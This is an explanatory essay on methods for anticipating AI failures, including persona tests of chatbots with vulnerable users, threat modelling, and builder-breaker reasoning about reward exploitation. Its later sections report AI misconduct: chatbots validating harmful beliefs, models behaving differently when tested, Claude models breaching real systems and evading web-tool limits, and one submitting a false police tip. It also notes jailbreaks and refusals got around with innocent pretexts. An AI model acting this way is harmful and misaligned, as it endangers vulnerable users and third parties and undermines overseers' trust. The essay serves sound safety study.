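Persona tests have exposed more everyday kinds of harm when the tester started from a person's situation instead of a list of forbidden requests. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as agreement with a false belief, reassurance or permission to do something risky. Three psychiatrists helped write the resulting 30 profiles. The researchers ran each profile three times against each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

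The simulated users could not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so any harm had to come from how the chatbot responded to a person in trouble. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how concerning they were. Scores were highest with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. The chatbot often did something that would be kind in most conversations, such as validating a feeling, but that strengthened the belief or habit making the user ill.

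As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. This suggests that the user's vulnerability, and not only the topic, affected the chatbots' behavior. PersonaTeaming had no such control for its ordinary users. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the rest of the conversation also improved, for at least five more turns. A test that stopped after one message would have missed both the build-up of concerning behavior and the chance to interrupt it.

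The scores don't measure how often real users get such replies, because the simulated users were told to steer the chatbot towards a failure. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of 27 clinicians (r = 0.49), although the clinicians agreed with one another even less (r = 0.41). The clinicians found most of the exchanges realistic.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average score, 1.02, but one Anthropic model had played the users and another had judged most of the results. To check for favouritism, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the next-best model's 3.02. However, the 3.02 came from the original judge, and a complete check would have retested the other models too. Most newer models scored better than their predecessors, but xAI's Grok did not. One of the researchers works for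 Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings and makes a chatbot that was not among the nine tested.

People can play vulnerable users as well. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), a researcher posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas. Clark reports 19 endorsements out of a possible 60, though the paper's breakdown adds up to 20. None of the chatbots supported trying cocaine, and only one supported taking a knife to school, but nine approved of a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Every chatbot responded immediately when a teenager mentioned suicide or violence openly, but three supported the girl when she referred to suicide indirectly, apparently without recognizing the reference.

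We would expect this pattern if developers had tested mainly for obvious danger words. It also resembles the clinic's refill request that mentioned chest pain in its last line. Clark chose the chatbots and the scenarios, praised the chatbots during the conversations and pressed them for a clear answer. The overall rate is therefore less informative than the difference between the results for open and veiled dangers.

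Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, guarded better against bias. They adapted three teenage patients from validated teaching cases, and one researcher used the same standard prompts with 25 chatbots. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They considered 83 per cent of conversations with general assistants appropriate, but only 22 per cent of those with companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. General assistants recognised that the teenager needed further care in 90 per cent of conversations, and companion chatbots in 40 per cent.

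In the best-known test of this kind, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. Each persona had 20 prepared prompts on self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse, according to *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025). CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice within minutes. The group then collected 1,200 responses, which would be 20 for each prompt, and flagged more than half as harmful, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*.

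A campaign group chose both the prompts and the standard of harm, so the "more than half" figure applies to those 60 prompts, not to teenagers' conversations in general. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of questions about eating and weight, found milder behaviour. When a persona repeatedly asked how to lose weight fast, the chatbots responded sympathetically but explained why it was a bad idea. But they rarely asked for more information, so they could easily have missed a sign of illness that the teenager hadn't mentioned.

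Reports from real teenagers suggest that the kind of failure found with personas also happens outside tests. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure relies on their memory and interpretation, and it counts people, whereas the persona tests count replies, so it can't confirm any particular success rate.

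### What the developers already knew

None of these researchers compared their findings with the developers' own lists of risks, so the tests don't show how many of the failures were new to the companies. The companies already knew about most of the general dangers. Brewster and colleagues found that all ten general assistants had published policies on self-harm, as did seven of the 15 companion chatbots. Krueger's tests at OpenAI had turned up similar replies about five years before CCDH's researchers posed as teenagers. In its response to CCDH, reported by PBS, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to direct people who mention self-harm towards professionals or people they trust. CCDH's researchers had got around refusals by giving an innocent reason for asking.

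CCDH therefore seems to have shown that a known danger persisted, and its transcripts put public pressure on the company. The danger's persistence may still count as an overlooked failure, but a technique deserves less credit for confirming a known danger than for finding a new one.

The companies are less likely to have anticipated some of the specific failure modes. Four of the chatbots Clark tested asked users at sign-up to confirm that they were at least 18, then readily counselled someone who claimed to be much younger. The developers had evidently thought about age, but perhaps not about a user who gives one age on the form and another in the conversation. They may not have anticipated the indirect reference to suicide either. To find out, a tester could ask the company for a dated list of its past tests before showing it any transcripts. The clinic could likewise have its developers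 hand over their test messages before anyone starts writing as the night cleaner.

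## Imagining an attacker or a worst case

Adversarial imagining takes the perspective of someone who, unlike the night cleaner, wants the clinic's assistant to fail or wants something from it that they shouldn't have. When software engineers do this systematically, they call it threat modelling.

### Tracing a path to harm

The team first decides who the adversary is, what they want, what access they have, and how much time, money and skill they have. It then traces the steps from that starting point to the harm and asks what would stop the adversary at each step.

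A team can start by writing an attacker persona, or "persona non grata". Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, builds one from a motive, a goal, a set of skills and the misuses that follow from them. Her example, Mike, used to install radio-controlled sewage equipment for a contractor. The local authority turned him down for a job, and he wants to flood its parks with sewage and make it look like a malfunction. Mead took the story from a real attack in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. The motive is useful because it explains the disguise, which a team might not consider if it only asked whether someone could hack the pumps. But Mead wrote the persona after the attack, so it doesn't show that a persona would have predicted it.

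For the clinic, suppose the adversary is a patient's former partner, who wants to know when she will be in the building. He knows her name and date of birth, has a phone and a free evening, and has no technical skill. The path might have four steps:

1. He writes to the assistant as if he were the patient and says he has a new number.
2. The assistant changes the number on her record.
3. He asks when the next appointment is, and the assistant tells him.
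4. Her reminders now go to him, and she stops getting any.

The clinic can't prevent the first step, because anyone can send a message. It can block the second by letting only the receptionist change a patient's phone number, which also removes the fourth. The third needs a separate fix, such as sending appointment details only to the number already on file. The failure mode is "The assistant gives appointment times to anyone who knows a patient's name and date of birth", and a developer can test for it in five minutes.

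With the fix for the third step, the message may reach the patient's father, because in some families the number on file belongs to a shared phone. The team can't see this flaw. They didn't learn about the shared phones by reasoning as an attacker, and if the exercise made them feel safer, they might be less likely to look for what they had missed about patients.

It also helps to ask who would notice the attack afterwards. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* compared security experts with graduate students who were new to security modelling. Together, the students covered most of the experts' threats and added others, but they focused on preventing attacks, while the experts gave more weight to limiting the damage. The clinic could limit the damage by texting the old number whenever somebody changes it.

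### Five ways to organise the search

Threat modellers use several formats, which differ mainly in where the team starts.

| Format | Starting point | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker persona | A person with a motive | The former partner |
| Prompt cards | A card drawn from a deck | "What if the attacker had plenty of time?" |
| STRIDE | A diagram and six categories of threat | Can someone tamper with the refill queue? |
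| Misuse case | A written story of one misuse | How a stranger moves someone's appointment |
| Attack tree | The attacker's goal, split into ways of reaching it | Every way to learn when a patient will visit |

STRIDE, which Microsoft adopted widely, is named after the initials of its six threat categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data or code), repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service (making the system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers reserved for others). According to Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, analysts diagram how data moves through the system and match each part of the diagram to the categories that apply. For example, a user can spoof or repudiate, while a running program is open to all six. The analysts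 then work through a checklist of specific threats for each match and write up those that fit.

The categories need some adapting for AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include contaminating training data, and treats jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) as elevation of privilege. At the clinic, a patient who persuaded the assistant to mark her own refill as approved would have gained the nurse's power without touching any code.

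STRIDE is more like HAZOP than role-play, because the analyst never has to imagine being someone else. Attacker personas are much closer to the other perspective-taking techniques. Comparing STRIDE with attacker personas therefore gives direct evidence on whether analysts find more failures by changing perspective than by going through a system methodically.

Security Cards, the deck that Mead studied, falls somewhere between them. Its cards cover the attacker's motivations, resources and methods, and the human impact of an attack. Mead also describes a hybrid method in which users, engineers and security specialists sort the cards by relevance and risk, then list who might attack and how. The team keeps even unlikely ideas at this stage. Later it drops attackers who have no realistic way in and writes misuse cases for the rest.

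### What the comparisons found

Mead's institute, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, tested STRIDE, Security Cards and attacker personas with more than 250 people, from novices to professionals. The participants worked in teams on two systems, an aircraft maintenance application and a drone. Each team learned one method and used it on one system, then learned a second method and used it on the other system. The researchers' reference list consisted of the kinds of threat that professionals had identified.

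Teams using Security Cards found the most kinds of threat, but results varied substantially between teams, as they did with STRIDE. Teams using attacker personas searched more narrowly and agreed with each other the most. No method led teams to report most of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never reported certain kinds of threat.

Agreement between teams has a drawback when the aim is to find what others missed. If every team using an attacker persona reports much the same threats, a second team adds little. Two teams using Security Cards would probably find a wider range of threats, provided somebody has time to check their lists.

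That checking could take considerable work, because some methods produced many kinds of threat that weren't on the professionals' list. Mead notes that these may be false alarms or just unusual. The comparison doesn't separate the two, so a method gets no credit for finding an unusual threat that is real.

Scandariato and colleagues give firmer numbers for STRIDE alone. Ten teams of master's students each spent an average of about 25 hours analysing an online newspaper system. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 false ones, and missed 38.7. On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36 per cent of the actual threats. One team found 53 threats and missed two, and another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

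The students also didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they better understood the size of the task. But the researchers took the missing threats from STRIDE's own catalogue, so the 36 per cent figure measures how thoroughly beginners applied the checklist and would leave out any threat not in the catalogue, however serious.

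Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, report that practitioners found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, as students had in two earlier experiments. Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre, who ran an earlier comparison in 2009, also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent replication. However, they had devised a standard template for misuse cases, so they had no obvious reason to favour attack trees. Attack trees probably did better because they make people list alternatives, while a misuse case follows one story to its end. Once the clinic has written "ask the assistant" under "learn when a patient will visit", the next branch might be "phone the receptionist", which has nothing to do with AI.

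Results from single experiments in this field don't always replicate. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) describes a study in which a visual method was more effective than a textual one for finding threats. When the researchers repeated that study, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats found. Mbaka and Tuma's own experiment, with 45 students, compared going through a diagram one element at a time with going through it one interaction at a time. Neither variant was significantly more accurate or faster.

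The order of work may affect which threats people find. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma and colleagues (2021) studied 15 participants at two car companies. Those who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats, and overall productivity was the same. A team with only an afternoon should probably begin with the harms it most fears, although a threat may seem low-priority only because nobody has thought about it for long.

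### A test against real attacks

All of these studies judged threats on paper. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, studied threat modelling in daily work at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Twenty-five staff took a one-hour class in 2017 and then each spent an hour applying a method that began as military strategy. They named the asset their work most depended on, listed what it needed to function, and asked what could exploit each weakness.

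The staff proposed 147 defences, of which 64 per cent were new to the organisation. Over the next 120 days, the defences it adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts and stopped the hijacking of five privileged accounts. They also led to the repair of three previously unknown web-server weaknesses.

Those three weaknesses are among the best evidence that threat modelling can find overlooked failures, since they were real and professionals had missed them. But there was no comparison group. The staff might have had many of the same ideas if they had spent two hours thinking about security without any method, and other defences might have stopped some of the 541 attempts. The staff also knew their own systems well, unlike student teams in a laboratory.

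### Threat modelling for AI systems

Newer methods add threats specific to AI, but they still leave large gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of these methods to a real company's system, which used a language model to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten major risks from OWASP, a software security foundation, nine of which applied to this system.

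All three methods identified three of the nine risks: poisoned data, leaks of sensitive information, and requests that use up computing power. Two of the methods also identified a fourth, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input. None identified the other five: supply-chain weaknesses, misinformation, leaks of the system's own instructions, unchecked use of the model's output, and "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it should have).

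The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to decide which threats matched which risks. Still, the omitted risks, misinformation and excessive agency, can both do harm without an attacker, when staff trust a wrong answer or let the model act on it. Seven members of the company's development team read the results and rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. They valued what the methods did find, and one said of data leaks that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

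Using a language model to search for threats still leaves gaps. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) catalogued 48 threats to a payment system for AI agents that buy things on a user's behalf. A language model then ran a STRIDE analysis of five versions of the system. Its 124 entries fully covered 19 of the 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Two outside security specialists confirmed that the 16 missed threats were valid and distinct.

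None of the 124 entries added a threat to the catalogue, and many must have repeated one another. The researchers compared the model's entries with their own catalogue. They ran the model only once per version, so further runs might have found more. Another language model matched the entries to the catalogue, and if it matched them too loosely, it could have counted a new threat as an old one.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

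A team can also imagine opposition to its plan through devil's advocacy, in which the leader asks someone to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. Intelligence agencies teach this as a "structured analytic technique", a procedure meant to make analysts question a favoured conclusion. Experiments with ordinary groups can test the technique more quickly than agency work, where it may take years to learn whether a conclusion was right.

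Studies of group decision-making suggest that an assigned critic is better than none. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, summarizes earlier research in which devil's advocacy worked better than relying on expert advice without any built-in conflict. So did dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

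A critic assigned to disagree is less effective than someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case with group members whose arguments were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a higher sum, presented either as a true opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter. The words were identical, so only the participants' belief about the speaker's sincerity differed. Researchers then counted and sorted the thoughts that participants listed. In that line of research, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

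Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions that people proposed. They compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The real dissenter did better than all three. The result for the second kind is the most surprising, because that person believed the argument and everyone knew it, yet being told to make the argument still seems to have weakened it.

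In the *Behavioral Scientist* interview "Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making," Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a mistaken dissenter makes it easier for others to break with the majority. The experiments counted thoughts and solutions, not real failures, so a group with a true dissenter might have more good ideas and still miss the important fault.

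The clinic should look for someone who already has doubts before assigning a developer to argue against the plan. The receptionist who expects patients to hate the assistant may be wrong about most of them, but she will defend her view when a colleague argues back. If everyone supports the plan, an assigned critic is a reasonable second choice. A premortem may avoid part of the problem with assigned critics, because participants pretend that the project has failed but can give reasons they believe.

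### Treating the AI system as the one that searches

Training by reward strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not anyone intended it. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, helped make GPT-4o overly flattering. A team can anticipate such results by treating the system as an adversary and reasoning as if it were searching its instructions and rewards for loopholes, even if it doesn't want anything.

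The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has used a version of this reasoning with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train a system. A breaker then describes a harmful system that the training could produce and that would still do well by the builder's measures. The scenario must be consistent with what is known, but it doesn't have to be likely. The builder then changes the proposal, and the breaker tries again.

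Suppose the clinic's supplier wants to train the assistant further, and two developers take the roles.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Reward it for clearing messages quickly | It files everything as routine |
| Reward it for patients' ratings as well | It tells worried patients that everything is fine |
| Have the nurse grade a sample of conversations | It stops asking about symptoms, so the conversations contain nothing alarming |
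| Also check what happened to those patients a week later | It does well on common complaints and badly on rare ones that the sample missed |

The third reply is the most useful because it shows a flaw in a proposal that sounds sensible. The nurse can grade only what is written down, and a patient may never mention chest pain unless asked. The developers have found this problem without training anything, and they can test for it by checking how often the assistant asks a follow-up question.

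The method is based on what people in computer security call the security mindset, the habit of asking how something could be made to fail instead of how it normally works. It is useful for AI because a deliberate search can find flaws that would rarely turn up by chance. Suppose one message in a million would make the assistant reveal another patient's records. At 200 messages a day, the clinic would hit that flaw by accident about once in 14 years. An attacker, or a training process, that tried a million different messages would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and could then use it every time.

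Training is only partly like an attacker. An attacker looks for the flaw that does the most damage or pays the best, while training reinforces any behaviour that scores highly, much of which is harmless or what the developers wanted. A breaker who starts from the reward, as in the table, will probably describe more realistic failures than one who starts from a catastrophe and works back.

The rules also favour the breaker, who can nearly always find one more story that nothing rules out. If the clinic waited until its developers ran out of objections, it would never switch the assistant on, and patients would go on waiting for someone to answer the phone, a harm the game doesn't count. The strict standard makes more sense when the first serious failure couldn't be undone, because the team couldn't then learn from it. For most of the clinic's decisions, the supplier could ask the breaker for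 a test with each story, and act on the stories that the tests support.

There is also no obvious way to measure the method's recall, because it produces arguments about systems that may never exist, and a good objection usually stops anyone from building the system it describes. A team could still test the method on past cases by giving breakers an old training plan and seeing whether they describe what later went wrong. This would only work if the breakers didn't already know the outcome.

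### Harms that nobody intends

Imagining an attacker wouldn't have helped the clinic find the refill request that mentions chest pain, because the patient meant no harm, the assistant followed its rules, and the nurse was home for the weekend. OpenAI's safety checks before the GPT-4o update had a similar gap.

Failures caused by neglect are especially hard to find by imagining an attacker, because they happen when nobody acts. If no one updates the assistant when the clinic changes its holiday hours, patients will arrive at a locked door. A team that spends its afternoon imagining fraudsters may also choose defences that make neglect worse. Strict identity checks would stop the former partner, but they might also shut out a frail patient who can't remember which number she registered.

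One remedy is to trace how harm could happen without assuming that anyone intends it. The method that Stevens and colleagues taught in New York already allows this, because its users ask what could take advantage of a weakness, and the answer can be a foreign hacker or a badly trained colleague. At the clinic, it could also be a power cut or a bank holiday.

The team can also imagine a worst case without an attacker. They list what the assistant depends on, such as the nurse being at work, the queue being a normal length, and the supplier not having changed the model. Then they assume that several of these fail in the same week and trace what happens to one patient's message. They do this to find safeguards that rely on each other. For example, the nurse may be the safeguard against the model's mistakes, while the model is supposed to keep her queue short enough to read.

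The clinic should also consider whether one event could cause several of the failures. Suppose the nurse is ill on 2 per cent of Mondays and the queue is twice its usual length on 5 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on one Monday in 1,000, or about once in 19 years. But flu keeps nurses at home and also makes patients write more messages. If the queue is doubled on half of the Mondays when the nurse is ill, the two would coincide on one Monday in 100, or about once every two years.

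## Combining the techniques and checking what they turn up

Trying every exercise could take the clinic a month and produce several lists that mostly repeat one another. The clinic needs to pick the exercises that suit its situation, do them in a sensible order, and then find out which of the imagined failures are real.

### Choosing a technique

| Technique | Kind of overlooking it addresses | What it needs | Cost | Typical false alarms | Evidence |
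|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Somebody knows but hasn't said so | A plan and the people who will carry it out | One to three hours for the whole team | Bad luck, vague worries | One blind comparison on a real case, with few teams |
| Simulated interaction | Nobody has considered how people will react to each other | Role sheets and several players | Up to an hour a session, for several sessions | Behaviour that the role sheet dictated | Good for predicting decisions, untested for finding failures |
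| Viewpoint-based review | Reviewers all notice the same faults | A written design and a task for each reader | One reader's time per viewpoint | Ambiguities that would trouble nobody | Better than unguided reading, perhaps worse than a good checklist |
| Persona testing | Testers don't write like users | A running system and a rule for judging replies | Little per message, more for checking replies | Caricatures, a judge's mistakes | Proves a failure can happen, but no fair comparison with other tests |
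| Attacker persona | Nobody has considered misuse | A motive, a goal and a level of access | An hour or two | Attackers with no realistic way in | Narrower than a card deck in one large comparison |
| Asking stakeholders | Nobody on the team knows the fact | Patients, staff and neighbours willing to talk | About an hour each | Problems the system didn't cause | Far more accurate than imagining, in a study of couples |
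| Standard hazard analysis | Nobody has looked at some part of the system | A diagram and a facilitator | Often 30 staff hours or more | Deviations that can't happen | FMEA anticipated about 60 to 70 per cent of recorded incidents |

A team can guess why it overlooks failures by reviewing its last few unpleasant surprises and asking who knew about them beforehand. If the receptionist knew every time, a premortem is a good choice. If nobody knew, the team should spend the hour talking to patients instead.

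### Writing alone before talking

Whichever exercises a team picks, its members should write down their own ideas before discussing them. Psychologists have compared groups that brainstorm together with "nominal groups", in which the same number of people work alone and the experimenter pools their ideas. Nominal groups generally produce more ideas and better ones, and the difference tends to grow with group size.

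Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. They considered three explanations: people in groups leave the work to others, they fear being judged, or they can't speak while someone else is talking. In the first experiment, people produced more ideas when they expected the experimenters to assess them personally, but whether they worked alone or together still made a major difference. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, identifies waiting to speak as the main cause.

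The experiment on auditors and fraud risks fits this only partly, because taking turns worked as well as silent writing. Perhaps an orderly round, in which everyone knows when their turn will come, does less harm than a discussion in which people compete for a chance to speak. The question doesn't arise in a premortem, because people write their reasons before they take turns reading them out.

Judging meetings by the number of ideas they produce may also undervalue them. Sutton and Hargadon (1996), in *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, studied a product design firm and objected that researchers had judged brainstorming mainly by how efficiently it produced ideas, without asking how or why companies use it. The most useful moment of the clinic's premortem came when the developers heard the nurse say that nobody opens the queue until Monday. If the lists had been collected by email, the developers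 would have read the same words but might not have asked her about them.

Discussion seems to work better for judging possible failures than for generating them. *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) reports four studies in which pairs made numerical estimates. People gave too little weight to their partner's estimate, especially when it was far from their own, and having to agree on a joint estimate through discussion made the pairs more accurate. Team members could therefore list possible failures separately, estimate separately how likely each one is, and use the meeting to discuss those on which their estimates differ most.

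### Imagined viewpoints, then real people, then a sweep

After the solo writing, the team can take up other viewpoints through design reviews, role-play and an attacker persona. It makes sense to do this before consulting real patients or pharmacists, whose time is scarce. Someone who has tried to write the pharmacy's instructions is more likely to ask a pharmacist a precise question, such as whom she phones when a dose looks wrong, rather than a vague one about AI.

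The team risks growing attached to what it imagined. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people who had just taken someone else's perspective were sometimes more confident but no more accurate. The interviewer should start with an open question, let the pharmacist describe her own problems, and introduce the team's list only at the end. Role thinking should wait until after the interviews, because guessing how a patient feels is pointless when the team is about to meet one.

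A systematic sweep, such as a HAZOP, comes last. At Savannah River, 26 per cent of the risks that teams decided to track appeared only in the later part-by-part review, so leaving it out would be a mistake. But a HAZOP produces a neat, official-looking list, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who have seen such a list will think less about what it omits. Doing the sweep first because it finds the most would make sense if the team had time for only one exercise.

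Nobody has tested this order against its reverse. The exercises that come first also get too much credit, as they did at Savannah River. An organisation that wants to measure the techniques should have half its teams work in the reverse order.

### Judging a failure that somebody has imagined

People who have imagined a failure tend to think it more likely, even though they have learned nothing new about the system. Students in Keysor and colleagues' study, for instance, lost confidence in the password plan just by imagining that it had failed.

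This helps when a team is overconfident, but it can distort the ranking of risks. If the clinic's team spends 20 minutes on the former partner who wants to know when a patient will be in the building, and two minutes on the refill queue, the former partner will probably seem the greater danger. Each detail the team adds makes his story more vivid but less likely, because every added step has to happen too.

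One remedy is to break the story into steps that somebody can check. Suppose the clinic gets 60 refill requests a week, one in 200 mentions an urgent symptom, and the assistant misses half of those. On average, it would miss 60 × 1/200 × 1/2 = 0.15 urgent symptoms a week, or about one every seven weeks. The doctor can check how often requests mention urgent symptoms by reading old ones, and the developers can check how often the assistant misses them by testing it. Preferably, someone other than the person who thought of the failure should make the estimates.

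Some of the numbers will still be guesses, but there may be a simple way to improve them. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* proposes that people make an estimate, make a second one from the perspective of someone they often disagree with, and average the two. It reports that this worked in five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults.

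Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on either side of the truth. Suppose a developer guesses that 60 per cent of patients over 70 will use the assistant, and that her most sceptical colleague would say 20. If the true figure is 35, the guesses are off by 25 and 15 points, but their average, 40, is off by only 5. But answering as a friend with whom one usually agrees worked no better than guessing again, according to the researchers' essay in Behavioral Scientist, *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*.

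The finding is disputed. Other researchers reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and found no gain in accuracy. Three later experiments, with 2,884 people, suggest that the disagreeing viewpoint helps on difficult questions and hurts on easy ones.

The method does much worse when the true answer is close to 0 or 100 per cent, as van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020) acknowledge in *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*. This limit is more important for a safety team, because serious failures are usually rare. If one refill request in 200 mentions an urgent symptom, a developer who guesses 1 per cent is off by half a point. If she then imagines that a pessimistic colleague would say 15, her average is 8 per cent, which is 16 times too high. The method suits questions such as how many patients will use the assistant or how long the nurse will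 take over each request, but somebody should count rare events instead of estimating them.

Another option is to argue with a real opponent, who may not have to be human. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* notes that people avoid arguing because it is awkward or hard to arrange, and reports that arguing with a language model improved predictions that had been inaccurate. A manager could try this before a meeting. But people don't know beforehand which of their predictions are inaccurate, so it also matters whether the argument makes accurate predictions worse.

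### Turning a scenario into a test, a monitor or a forecast

An estimate is only a stopgap until someone can check for the failure directly. If a tester can cause the failure on purpose, the team should write a test for it. If it depends on what patients and staff do after launch, the team should monitor the live system for it. If it depends on a future event outside the clinic's control, a dated forecast may be the best the team can do.

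Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety test to one question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The inputs can include harmless requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The clinic's refill request belongs in this group. To turn it into a test, the developers need a set of messages and a definition of the right response. They might write 20 refill requests that mention an urgent symptom, some openly and some in passing, and 20 that don't. The second 20 are needed because an assistant that flagged every message would pass the first 20 but leave the nurse with too many messages to review.

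A system may behave unexpectedly worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect explanations shifting them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

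The clinic's developers should therefore make their test messages look like ordinary patients' messages, including the typing errors, and mix them with routine requests. They should also expect the failure rate to change after launch, which is a reason to monitor even the failures they have already tested for.

A monitor needs a signal, a threshold and a person who will act when the signal crosses it. For the chest-pain failure, the doctor could read 50 refill requests a week that the assistant had filed as routine. The clinic could agree beforehand to switch off automatic filing if she finds one urgent symptom. Agreeing on the threshold early makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, but there was no rule for how that feeling should affect the decision to launch.

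A forecast needs a probability and a question that will have a clear answer by a certain date. "In the third month, the clinic will get at least 90 per cent as many phone calls as before the launch" can be checked, unlike "Patients may not like the assistant", which can never turn out to be wrong. Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the receptionist gives the phone call forecast a 70 per cent chance and it comes true, her score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, her score is 0.49. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. One forecast proves little about her judgement, but after 20 the clinic will have some idea whether to trust her probabilities.

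### How long Anthropic took to notice

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case that shows how much can depend on monitoring. The company searched for instances in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

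Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026. In August, staff preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

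Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less severe behaviour. It describes four kinds of action: using a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary for the PyTorchKR forum, Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts from July onwards, and looked for milder actions only after searching for serious ones.

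In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip that it had seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. According to the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic). The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

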